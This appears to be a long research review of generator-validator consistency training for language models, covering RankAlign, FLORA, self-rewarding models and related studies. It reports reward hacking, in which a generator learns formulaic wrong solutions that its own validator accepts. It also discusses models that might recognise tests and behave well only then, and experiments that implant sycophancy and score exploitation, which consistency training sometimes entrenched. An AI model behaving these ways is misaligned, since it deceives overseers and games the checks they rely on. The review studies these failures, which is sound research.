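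*S2R* (2025) teaches a model to check and correct its own mathematics, and reports that accuracy also rose on other tasks, from 37.9% to 61.6% on a logic test and from 61.1% to 90.8% on common-sense questions. These figures measure final answers, so they don't show that the checking itself improved. The starting model also had no instruction tuning. The ordinary instruction-tuned version scores the same 61.6% on the logic test without any training in self-checking. It scores 81.2% on the common-sense questions, which is below the *S2R* model, so self-checking may account for some of the gain there.

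*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) may be the most useful comparison for RankAlign. It trained models on two tasks, one with numerical confidence scores and one with comparisons. Improvement on one did not reliably carry over to the other, and training on comparisons did not make the numerical scores better calibrated. RankAlign also trains only on comparisons and has the same weakness, since its validator gets better at ranking but not at deciding when to say Yes. In the 2025 paper, training on both tasks together worked better than training on a single task for subjects outside the training data, raising AUROC from 75% to 79% on medical questions and from 63% to 66% on legal ones.

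Rodriguez and colleagues trained each RankAlign model on a single task. No one appears to have trained a RankAlign model on several tasks at once and tested it on another.

### A more decisive test

The cross-task table covers four tasks and two models of similar size, with one training run for each combination. This is too little data to tell whether the results for word-meaning tasks apply to such tasks in general or only to the two datasets tested. Three or four datasets of each kind would help show whether training on any question-answering dataset harms performance on the other tasks, or whether TriviaQA is unusual. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the correlation varies by chance. The baseline DPO-V2G failed on Gemma but worked well on Llama, so single runs of this kind of training are weak evidence.

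The tests would also need larger models, since the losses after training on LAMBADA and TriviaQA might shrink or vanish at the sizes developers use. A control that randomly orders each training pair would help. If it also changed correlations on other tasks by ten points, RankAlign's gains and losses could not be attributed to the generator's ranking. Each test should also report how many correct and incorrect answers the validator accepts on the new task.

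## Should the generator learn from the validator instead?

Training can bring a generator and a validator into agreement by changing either one. It makes sense to change the less accurate one, because otherwise the more accurate one would learn the other's mistakes. RankAlign changes the validator regardless of which is more accurate.

Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured the generator and the validator on the same scale. The table gives the AUROC of untrained models, computed within each prompt, with generator scores corrected for how common each answer is.

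| Task | Model | Generator | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Gemma-2-9b-it | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| Instructions | Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 | 82.1 |
| Coding | Gemma-4-31b-it | 72.9 | 90.8 |
| Coding | Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 | 81.7 |
| Categories | Gemma-2-9b-it | 81.2 | 94.9 |
| Categories | Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 | 95.6 |

The validator was well ahead in five of the six cases. But the researchers aimed to study tasks with strong validators and excluded any model whose validator had an AUROC below 65%, so this doesn't show that validators are usually better. On other tasks, the validator can improve by learning from the generator. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's validator became better at judging synonyms when RankAlign trained it to follow the generator.

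### RankAlign in reverse

RankAlign-V2G trains the generator to follow the validator. For each pair of answers, the preferred one is the answer with the higher log p(Yes) after its validator prompt, and the loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ log p(preferred answer | its prompt) − log p(other answer | its prompt) ] )

The table compares the two directions. The last two columns show the generator before and after training with RankAlign-V2G.

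| Task | Model | Correlation before | RankAlign | RankAlign-V2G | Accuracy at rank 100 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Gemma-2-2B | 76.4 | 94.2 | 87.1 | 83.7 → 90.2 | 19.4 → 43.1 |
| Categories | Llama-3.2-3B | 78.5 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 84.7 → 90.8 | 9.7 → 49.6 |
| SWORDS | Gemma-2-2B | 58.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 77.7 → 79.3 | 17.9 → 19.2 |
| SWORDS | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8 | 80.0 | 55.9 | 76.2 → 77.6 | 23.6 → 23.3 |
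| SWORDS | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.7 | 65.3 | 57.0 | 75.4 → 49.1 | 15.4 → 0.0 |
| LAMBADA | Gemma-2-2B | 6.1 | 60.0 | 11.3 | 99.3 → 98.5 | 79.0 → 68.8 |
| LAMBADA | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 54.4 | 8.9 | 99.8 → 98.7 | 80.5 → 57.3 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma-2-2B | 19.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 88.6 → 71.6 | 52.8 → 17.0 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 13.0 | 70.0 | 53.9 | 86.8 → 64.3 | 47.3 → 20.2 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.3 | 65.4 | 50.4 | 92.2 → 83.8 | 54.6 → 37.7 |

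RankAlign produced the higher correlation in all ten cases, but on categories most developers would probably prefer the reverse method, RankAlign-V2G. RankAlign left Gemma's generator about as accurate as before, at 83.8%, while RankAlign-V2G raised its accuracy to 90.2% and more than doubled the mean reciprocal rank of correct answers. Incorrect answers moved slightly down the ranking, so the generator had not simply learned to favour every category name. The validator also lost less accuracy, with an AUROC of 95.6% compared with 93.5% under RankAlign.

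The results on SWORDS were poor. Gemma's correlation fell below its starting point, and its validator's AUROC dropped from 86.1% to 72.4%, even though the loss applies only to the generator. In the Instruct model, the correlation rose, but correct words almost disappeared from the top of the generator's ranking. Even so, the two base models seem to have learned something useful from SWORDS. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested them on categories, the mean reciprocal rank of correct answers had risen from 19.4 to 28.0 in Gemma and from 9.7 to 14.1 in Llama.

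RankAlign-V2G lowered the mean reciprocal rank on LAMBADA and TriviaQA in all five models. Every answer in these datasets is correct, so every training pair pushes one correct answer down relative to another. RankAlign has the same weakness, but it mainly harms the validator, which begins to reject correct answers. After training with RankAlign-V2G, four of the five validators accepted at least as many correct answers as before, and the fifth's acceptance rate fell from 64.3% to 52.7%.

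### Why the validator's ranking is hard to follow

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the validator's ranking may contain too little information to reshape the generator's distribution. Part of the problem may be how they measure that ranking. They keep a pair of answers only if their values of log p(Yes) differ by at least 0.15. If the validator gives one answer a 90% probability of Yes and another 99.9%, their log-odds differ by 4.7, a large difference in confidence. But their log-probabilities differ by only 0.10, so the pair is dropped. No two answers with a probability of Yes above 86% can form a pair, so the generator learns nothing about their order.

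This may be why RankAlign-V2G had 553 training pairs for Gemma on TriviaQA, while RankAlign had 3,753. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the researchers lowered the margin to 0.08 and got substantially better results.

Pairs from different questions cause another difficulty, because a generator has to divide its probability among all the possible answers to a question. Suppose a validator gives each of the seven noble gases a score near 100%, and gives a slightly lower score to an answer to another question. If the generator gives that other answer a probability of 60%, it would have to give each of the seven gases more than 60% to match the validator's order, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

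### What FLORA changes

FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment) keeps the idea of training the generator on the validator's order, but tries to avoid these problems. Rodriguez and colleagues pair only answers to the same prompt, and only if the validator's scores for them differ by more than a margin. Write y⁺ for the answer the validator prefers and y⁻ for the other. The loss is

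loss = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ) − λ_G Σ log p(answer | generator prompt) − λ_V Σ log p(true verdict | validator prompt)

The first sum covers any answers in the pair labeled "correct", and the second covers any with a label. The constants λ_G and λ_V weight the two sums. The score s is the frequency-corrected generator score, and the method has two versions that differ in the correction they use: FLORA-Neg uses the negative-prompt correction, and FLORA-PMI uses the unconditional one.

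When both answers come from the same prompt, the generator no longer has to meet the impossible requirement in the noble gas example, where an answer to an open question had to be as probable as the only sensible answer to another question.

The correction matters even within one prompt. When asked for a noble gas, the agent from the earlier example gives oganesson a probability of 4.5% and nitrogen 10%, although it is 90% sure that oganesson is right and nitrogen is wrong. With uncorrected scores, the first term of the loss would be 1.17, and training would push the generator to say oganesson more often than nitrogen. With the negative-prompt correction, oganesson scores 9 and nitrogen 1/9 before taking logarithms, so the loss is only 0.01 and FLORA would leave the agent, which is already consistent, almost unchanged.

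The paper's formulas don't specify whether training also changes the subtracted term. If it does, training could reduce the FLORA-PMI loss by making wrong answers more likely when there is no prompt, which would improve the score without improving any answer.

RankAlign's loss, like DPO's, can fall while both scores drop. The two sums address this weakness. The first keeps correct answers from losing probability along with incorrect ones. The second trains the validator to output Yes for correct answers and No for incorrect ones, so it learns the threshold for accepting an answer.

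### What the labels decide

FLORA also discards a pair if the validator's preferred answer is labeled "incorrect" or the other answer is labeled "correct". Without this rule, a mistaken validator would train the generator to prefer a wrong answer, and the first sum in the loss would sometimes push a correct answer up while the ranking term pushed it down.

When both answers have labels, the rule keeps only pairs that rank a correct answer above an incorrect one. It drops pairs of two correct answers, so training on labelled pairs never pushes a correct answer down. That removes the cause of the damage on TriviaQA.

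But the labels alone would then give the same order for these pairs, so the validator only determines which pairs to leave out. It affects the order only when at least one answer has no label. FLORA allows for unlabeled answers, but the paper doesn't report how many of its training pairs included one, and the researchers had labels for the candidates they built.

A useful control would train the generator on every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, regardless of the validator's scores. If it did as well as FLORA, the improvement would come mostly from the labels, not from learning from the validator. The paper reports no such control. Its supervised baseline uses the same labels, but only through the two sums and without ranking.

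### Results on instructions, code and categories

The candidates in FLORA's tests came mostly from other models. For instruction following, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that followed each IFEval prompt and others that broke one of its constraints. For coding, a dozen models wrote Python solutions, with at least ten passing and ten failing the unit tests for each problem. For categories, Rodriguez and colleagues took examples from published psychology experiments and added wrong ones from GPT-5 to the test set.

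These are the correlations between generator and validator on new prompts:

| Task | Model | Before | Supervised | Consistency | RankAlign | FLORA-PMI | FLORA-Neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Gemma-2-9b-it | 35.5 | 29.5 | 0.8 | 29.9 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| Instructions | Qwen-3.5-9B | 21.5 | 24.1 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 44.7 |
| Coding | Gemma-4-31b-it | 22.4 | 28.5 | 49.0 | 40.9 | 66.8 | 76.3 |
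| Coding | Qwen-3.5-9B | 30.4 | 56.3 | 53.5 | 69.5 | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| Categories | Gemma-2-9b-it | 48.0 | 64.0 | 50.8 | 75.2 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Categories | Qwen-3.5-9B | 42.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 69.4 |

And these are the generator's AUROC figures:

| Task | Model | Before | Supervised | Consistency | RankAlign | FLORA-PMI | FLORA-Neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Gemma-2-9b-it | 78.2 | 74.4 | 58.7 | 74.9 | 85.1 | 60.8 |
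| Instructions | Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 75.4 | 79.6 | 66.0 |
| Coding | Gemma-4-31b-it | 72.9 | 84.5 | 74.9 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Coding | Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 |
| Categories | Gemma-2-9b-it | 81.2 | 88.1 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| Categories | Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 88.2 |

The better version of FLORA beat every other method by 27 points of correlation in two cases, Gemma-2 on instructions and Gemma-4 on coding. It also led by 12 points for Qwen on instructions. For Gemma-2 on instructions, the next best result was the untrained model's 35.5, because all the baselines lowered the correlation.

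In the other three cases, categories with both models and coding with Qwen, FLORA's correlation was about a point lower than RankAlign's. Supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen a much higher generator AUROC on coding, 94.1% against 88.9%.

Choosing between the two versions of FLORA is difficult in practice. On instructions with Gemma-2, FLORA-PMI raised the generator's AUROC from 78.2% to 85.1%, while FLORA-Neg lowered it to 60.8%. The researchers scored every method on this task with the unconditional correction, which FLORA-PMI trains on, so the test may have put FLORA-Neg at a disadvantage. But a mismatch doesn't always hurt, since they seem to have used the same correction on coding, where FLORA-Neg was the better version for both models.

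### A hint in the code

The coding results may overstate what the generators learned about correctness. Rodriguez and colleagues capitalised the variable names only in the correct programs, so a generator could separate correct programs from incorrect ones by learning to prefer capitalised names, without understanding any better what the programs do.

This may explain why supervised fine-tuning, which trains the generator to imitate correct programs, did so well with Qwen. Changing the names in the wrong programs as well would show how much of each method's gain depends on the hint.

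The validators also had room to improve. With FLORA-Neg, their accuracy at threshold 0 rose most on coding, from 71.4% to 88.3% for Gemma-4 and from 65.3% to 78.3% for Qwen. Their AUROC rose by only 3 to 5 points, so a large part of the accuracy gain probably came from moving scores to the correct side of the threshold, which the validator term in the loss should do. Simpler training methods reached about the same accuracy, with 88.2% for Gemma-4 after consistency fine-tuning and 78.6% for Qwen after supervised fine-tuning.

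FLORA raised validator accuracy on instructions by 1 to 8 points. On categories, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points, which is within the standard errors, although the paper describes accuracy as preserved or improved everywhere. None of the validators began to reject everything, a clear improvement on RankAlign's results on TriviaQA.

### Which change made the difference

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained FLORA without the frequency correction, while still applying the correction when they tested the model:

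| Task | AUROC, full method | AUROC, no correction in training | Correlation, full method | Correlation, no correction in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 85.1 | 78.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 |
| Coding | 94.2 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 60.2 |
| Categories | 92.5 | 90.9 | 73.8 | 73.1 |

The correction clearly helped on coding. On instructions it improved the generator's AUROC but barely changed the correlation, which stayed at 61.1, about twice RankAlign's 29.9. The higher correlation there must therefore come mainly from FLORA's other changes, which are the pairs from a single prompt, the two likelihood sums and the rule for discarding pairs. The paper doesn't test these separately.

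The comparison with RankAlign also depends on whether the baseline trains the generator or the validator. It probably trains the generator, as its accuracy figures already suggested. The paper lists three differences between the baseline and FLORA: the baseline has no frequency correction, can pair answers to different prompts, and has no likelihood terms. Training the validator would be a bigger difference than any of these, but it isn't on the list. The column headed RankAlign is therefore probably RankAlign-V2G. If so, nobody has compared FLORA with the original RankAlign on the same data.

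RankAlign-V2G did far better in 2026 on new datasets than it had on SWORDS or TriviaQA. The new datasets have many right and wrong answers for every prompt, and most of the validators were much more accurate than the generators. Training the generator should work under these conditions.

### A better ranking and a better answer

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show any effect on the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. They test whether the generator's scores rank a fixed set of candidates correctly, and nearly all of them are texts the model would rarely write.

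The frequency correction makes this test even less like ordinary use, where a model chooses its words according to its uncorrected probabilities. An email with too few placeholders could get a low corrected score and still be the model's most likely response, because it is short and generic. To benefit from the better ranking, a developer would have to collect several responses and pick the one with the highest corrected score. But the developer could use the validator to choose instead, and on categories the validator was still more accurate than the generator after training.

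On instructions with Gemma-2-9b-it, the generator would be the better choice, since FLORA-PMI gave it an AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 79.4% for the validator. A generator that only copied the validator's ranking would be unlikely to score higher than the validator. The labels probably account for some of the difference, and the generator may also have kept some knowledge that the validator lacks.

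### Self-rewarding models

An older line of work also trains a generator on its own validator's preferences, but measures the answers the model writes. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions with human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each one out of five. The highest- and lowest-graded responses formed a pair for DPO, and the trained model repeated the process.

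Over the two rounds of DPO, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its grading also improved slightly, although no new grading examples had been added. It ranked 81.7% of pairs in the same order as people did, up from 78.7%. Training only on the best responses, without pairs, did not help.

Some of the increase in win rate may be due to length, because the responses became more than twice as long and judges tend to prefer longer ones. Improvements in mathematics and reasoning were small. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to extend the method to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

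The method needs a good validator, and changing the prompt can make a validator much worse. Yuan and colleagues found that, before the extra training on grading, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when prompted to add up points for separate qualities, but on only 26.6% when prompted to choose from a multiple-choice scale.

The method hardly worked with a smaller model. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated it with Mistral-7B. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate was 10.7%, the same as at the start. The generator was learning from a validator whose grades were right about 50% of the time on a standard test of preference judgements, which is no better than guessing.

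### Letting either side lead

Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared these grades with a second score, the implicit reward from DPO. This is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under a reference model, so it is a kind of generator score. Dividing by the reference probability removes some of the effect of how common an answer is, much as FLORA's correction does. In plain self-rewarding training, the two scores ranked 48% to 52% of answer pairs in opposite order, about the rate expected by chance.

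In their remedy, the direction of training depends on which signal is confident. When either the implicit reward or the validator favours one answer with a probability above 70%, training moves the other towards that answer. DPO uses only the pairs on which the two agree.

Over three rounds, this raised Mistral-7B's adjusted win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%. Using a separate reward model trained on outside preference data gave 15.9%. The agreement loss explains only part of the improvement to 24.9%. When the researchers repeated the last round without it, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%, about two thirds of that round's full gain.

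Confidence is also a risky way to decide whether the generator should learn from the validator or the reverse, because a model can be confidently wrong in both roles. Training the validator too doesn't guarantee that it keeps improving. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which also trains the model to judge its own judgements, agreement with people rose from 57.7% after the first round to 66.6% after the second, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth.

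Longer training against a model's own verdicts can fail completely. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a generator based on the same model's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing, because the generator had learned to write formulaic solutions that received a Yes even when they were wrong. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. FLORA's use of labels therefore looks like a sensible precaution, though it makes the validator's contribution harder to measure. FLORA is also less prone to this failure because it trains on a fixed set of candidates, so the generator can't produce new ones that the validator wrongly accepts.

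### Training the validator on the truth

RankAlign and FLORA both use one role's ranking to train the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained the validator on known answers and examined how this affected the generator.

They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with three sizes of Qwen2.5. At each step the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a simple program compared the final answers with the reference answers. The researchers dropped problems on which every solution was wrong, then selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The model judged whether each of these was right, and was rewarded only for correct verdicts. For comparison, they trained a second set of models in the usual way, with rewards only for correct solutions, and a third set that alternated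 between the two kinds of training.

The table gives average accuracy at solving problems on six mathematics benchmarks, and the average length of a response in tokens.

| Model | Solving only, accuracy | Judging only, accuracy | Alternating, accuracy | Solving only, tokens | Judging only, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
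| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only on judging solved about as many problems as models trained on solving, with much shorter responses. Chen and colleagues think the models trained on judging recognise their mistakes sooner and waste less text on fake checks. In a further test, the researchers gave models partial solutions with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and the models trained on judging recovered more often.

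This is the opposite of what happened in several RankAlign experiments, where training the validator damaged the generator. One likely reason is that these models can reason in writing before they give a verdict. Judging a solution to a mathematics problem often involves solving the problem, so the training gives practice at both. RankAlign trains only the validator's probability of answering "Yes", with no reasoning first. It trains that probability to match the generator's ranking, which contains no new information about which answers are correct.

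For the smallest model, though, matching the models trained on solving takes fairly little improvement. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 1.5B model scored 52.2% with majority voting over 32 answers before either kind of training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on judging. At 7B, the model trained on judging scored much lower than the one trained on solving on the AIME 2025 competition problems (11.7% against 18.1%), a gap that the average doesn't show.

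Chen and colleagues also argue that learning to solve problems does not make a model better at checking solutions. When the models judged solutions written by another model, this held for the two smaller ones but not for the largest, the 7B model. Training on solving raised its accuracy as a judge from 64.5% to 68.8%, close to the 69.5% it reached after training on judging. They tested no larger models and covered only mathematics, where a program can supply the labels.

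## Does closer agreement make a model more accurate or easier to oversee?

Chen and colleagues could reward correct verdicts because their mathematics problems came with known answers. Agreement appeals to developers because they can measure it without such answers, which they often lack. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a model whose generator and validator agree would report its beliefs more consistently, would not reverse an answer when asked again, and may be more useful for evaluation. Their 2026 paper pursues consistency on the intuition that it will also improve accuracy.

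Li and colleagues found that Alpaca-30B scored 10% higher on trivia where its generator and validator agreed, which gives that intuition some support. But the model scored 66.3% overall, so about 60% of the answers its validator disagreed with must still have been right. A developer who discarded those answers would lose more right ones than wrong ones.

High accuracy produces agreement, so the two are easy to confuse. If 95% of a generator's answers and 95% of its validator's verdicts on them are right, the validator can reject at most 10% of the answers. But high agreement doesn't imply accuracy, because a validator that accepts every answer may be accepting mostly wrong ones.

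### When agreement removes a check

In the earlier example, the generator gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the validator accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Training could make the validator copy the generator, or make the generator give only answers that the validator accepts. The numbers in this table are hypothetical.

| | Before training | Validator copies generator | Generator follows validator |
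|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 48 | 57 | 86 |
| Right answers rejected | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 38 | 14 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 56% | 95% | 100% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 86% | 60% | 86% |

Before training, an answer is more likely to be right if the validator accepts it. Once the validator copies the generator, it accepts 95% of both right and wrong answers, so its approval no longer indicates whether an answer is right. Agreement rises from 56% to 95%, but the generator is no more accurate, and the validator catches 2 errors instead of 32.

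Training the generator does better. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 86% if the share of accepted answers that are right stays the same. But the validator accepts all 14 remaining errors, so using it to check the answers again would not catch them. The developer would need a different check to find them.

Real training is less extreme. RankAlign teaches the validator to rank answers rather than to accept or reject them, and several of its validators ended up rejecting more answers. Still, if the validator copied the generator's ranking perfectly, any cut-off on its score would select the same answers as some cut-off on the generator's score, so the validator would add no information beyond the generator's probabilities. Copying can make a validator more accurate where the generator is the better judge, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B on synonyms, but the validator then no longer provides an independent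 check. FLORA instead trains the generator, using correctness labels that add outside information and can correct errors the generator and validator share.

### Errors that models share with themselves

Generators and validators share many errors before anyone trains them to agree. *Verification Mirage* tested six small open vision-language models on five sets of medical-image questions. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh context. The verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time on average, and the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 model-dataset pairs, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones.

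General leniency doesn't explain all of this, because the adjusted odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for the model that had made it. A model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

When the researchers had the models solve each problem again from scratch, without seeing the answer they were judging, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong. Closer attention to the image wasn't enough to prevent mistakes either. After the researchers swapped each image for a similar one, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. The image clearly influenced the verdicts, but about as much when the model was right as when it was wrong.

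Repeated checking made little difference. Each model revised its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers ended up right, while 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong at the end but accepted by the model.

Checking improved when the model had to look for something specific. In the paper's method, MirageCheck, the model first answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer. It then writes a neutral question about whatever in the image would distinguish the two answers. In a fresh query, the model answers the neutral question without seeing either of the two answers, and in a final query it decides which of them the observation supports. The model continues to accept its original answer only if the observation supports it.

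In a preliminary trial, the check overturned 23.9% of the mistaken acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. Going by the counts in the paper, that raised the share of accepted answers that were right only from about 43% to 46%. The full method did better, with a false acceptance rate 14.6 percentage points below that of the best alternative that hid the original answer. It also improved balanced accuracy, the average of the validator's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. MirageCheck can withdraw an acceptance but never add one, so the naive agreement rate fell even as the validator became more accurate.

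Five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical image benchmarks than on general-purpose ones. The 71.0% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would approve its own errors in other subjects.

### Do consistent models repeat more mistakes?

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied ten larger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave each model a benchmark question and asked it to name a concept the question relies on, such as Bayes' rule. The model then had to produce something with a given property and, in a separate prompt, use or judge what it had produced. In one of the twelve tests, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct, then tried to answer the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium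 as an example, listed its attributes, and then denied that the example had all of them.

The researchers collected 3,951 results covering 491 concepts and rescaled the agreement rates so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then compared these rates with how often models repeated known mistakes, which physicians had confirmed and which models had made on realistic clinical cases. They calculated this repeat rate for each of 440 pairs of model and medical concept.

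The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. The regression coefficient was 1.116, so a model scoring 0.2 higher on consistency had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

I would be careful with this result because the pattern exists only between models, and there are only ten. They differ in training, size and much else, and any of these differences could explain it. When Mancoridis and Hitzig gave each model its own baseline in the regression, the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334. The association is also much weaker without one test, which concerns answers backed by incomplete reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that their score doesn't fully separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes.

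The study therefore doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less reliable. It does offer slight evidence against treating agreement as a sign of knowledge. If consistency reflected knowledge, a model should make fewer mistakes on the concepts it handles consistently. Mancoridis and Hitzig found no such pattern within models, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

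### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for consistency much more broadly. Standard training scores each response separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when someone compares responses, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Each sycophantic reply may look reasonable on its own, even though users with opposite opinions get opposite answers to the same question.

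Their proposal is to score related responses together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two related prompts, such as the same question from two users, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's responses. A function φ is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. One version of the training objective is then to maximise

usual training objective + λ × average of φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The same formula can cover paraphrases, logical implications, or a model's description of its own behaviour. Pres and colleagues class generator-validator training among the methods that use consistency as a means of improving the model, not as an end in itself.

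One objection is that someone still has to specify which responses should be consistent and how. Pres and colleagues reply that language models can do much of this specification, because it is much easier to notice that two responses conflict than to write consistent ones. That is probably true of plain contradictions, but it relies on the same assumption that checking is easier than producing, and *Verification Mirage* found that this assumption often failed.

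A model could also become consistent by saying very little, since vague answers rarely contradict each other. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues would keep the usual training for helpfulness or limit how far the model can drift. They concede that consistency might make a model too rigid for some tasks, and they leave open how large this effect would be. They think some loss of accuracy would be worth accepting in high-stakes uses to get a model that can reliably explain itself.

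Pres and colleagues also consider safety objections. If people judge whether a model's explanations match its behaviour, training may reward explanations that merely sound convincing. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might also lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave well only during them. They nevertheless expect more consistent models to be easier to oversee, because a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive, and a deceptive strategy should be harder to keep up across many related questions. They do not test this argument, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a misaligned model reported its own misalignment.

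### When the consistent behaviour is the fault

Pres and colleagues also cite a warning from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026). Africa and Mani deliberately gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults. To produce sycophancy, for instance, they fine-tuned models on mathematics exchanges in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. They then tested whether the models would also confirm wrong answers. They made 108 faulty models, applied seven kinds of consistency training, and measured the faults again.

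Five of the methods train a model on its own responses after scoring, filtering or revising them. The other two use pairs of prompts, one of which contains a cue that might bias the model, such as the user's opinion. Output matching (which Africa and Mani call BCT) trains the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it does to the one without. Activation matching (ACT) trains the model to have the same internal activations on both prompts.

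The table shows the share of runs, across all methods, in which each fault became less common. It also shows the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, for the two matching methods.

| Fault | Runs with a reduction | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
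| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

So consistency training often reduced two of the faults but usually made sycophancy worse. It also tended to make the faulty models more compliant with harmful requests. On a separate test of this, their average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

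Africa and Mani prove that a method that keeps the highest-scoring of several responses makes a fault more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it. This could explain why a fault spreads. For example, if half of a model's responses are sycophantic and these always score higher than the rest, the method will keep a sycophantic response 75% of the time when it chooses from two responses and 94% of the time when it chooses from four.

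In the experiments, however, most of the scores were only weakly related to the faults. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause was a shift in the kind of text the models learned from, regardless of which candidates the method chose. They make an exception for sycophancy, which they attribute to selection or scoring, because plain training on a model's own responses didn't increase it. I find this only partly convincing because, among the five methods that use the model's own responses, self-refinement and self-rewarding raised sycophancy the most, by 7.8 and 6.0 points, and neither chooses among several candidates as the paper describes them.

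More broadly, they propose that consistency training strengthens stable behaviours and weakens erratic ones. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the attempts to exploit scoring varied widely. However, they measured this by comparing the responses of two models of different sizes, which is only indirect evidence of how stable a behaviour is within one model.

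Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that both matching methods made Google's Gemma and Gemini models less sycophantic, with no loss of accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from their own results to how the models behaved before training. They say the Google models usually answered well when the prompt contained no cue, so training extended that behavior to prompts with a cue, whereas their own models often showed the fault even without one. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with the example they print, where the prompt without a cue contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

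Ordinary post-training also seems to protect against the problem. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. The warning therefore applies mainly to developers who train for consistency before they train for human preferences.

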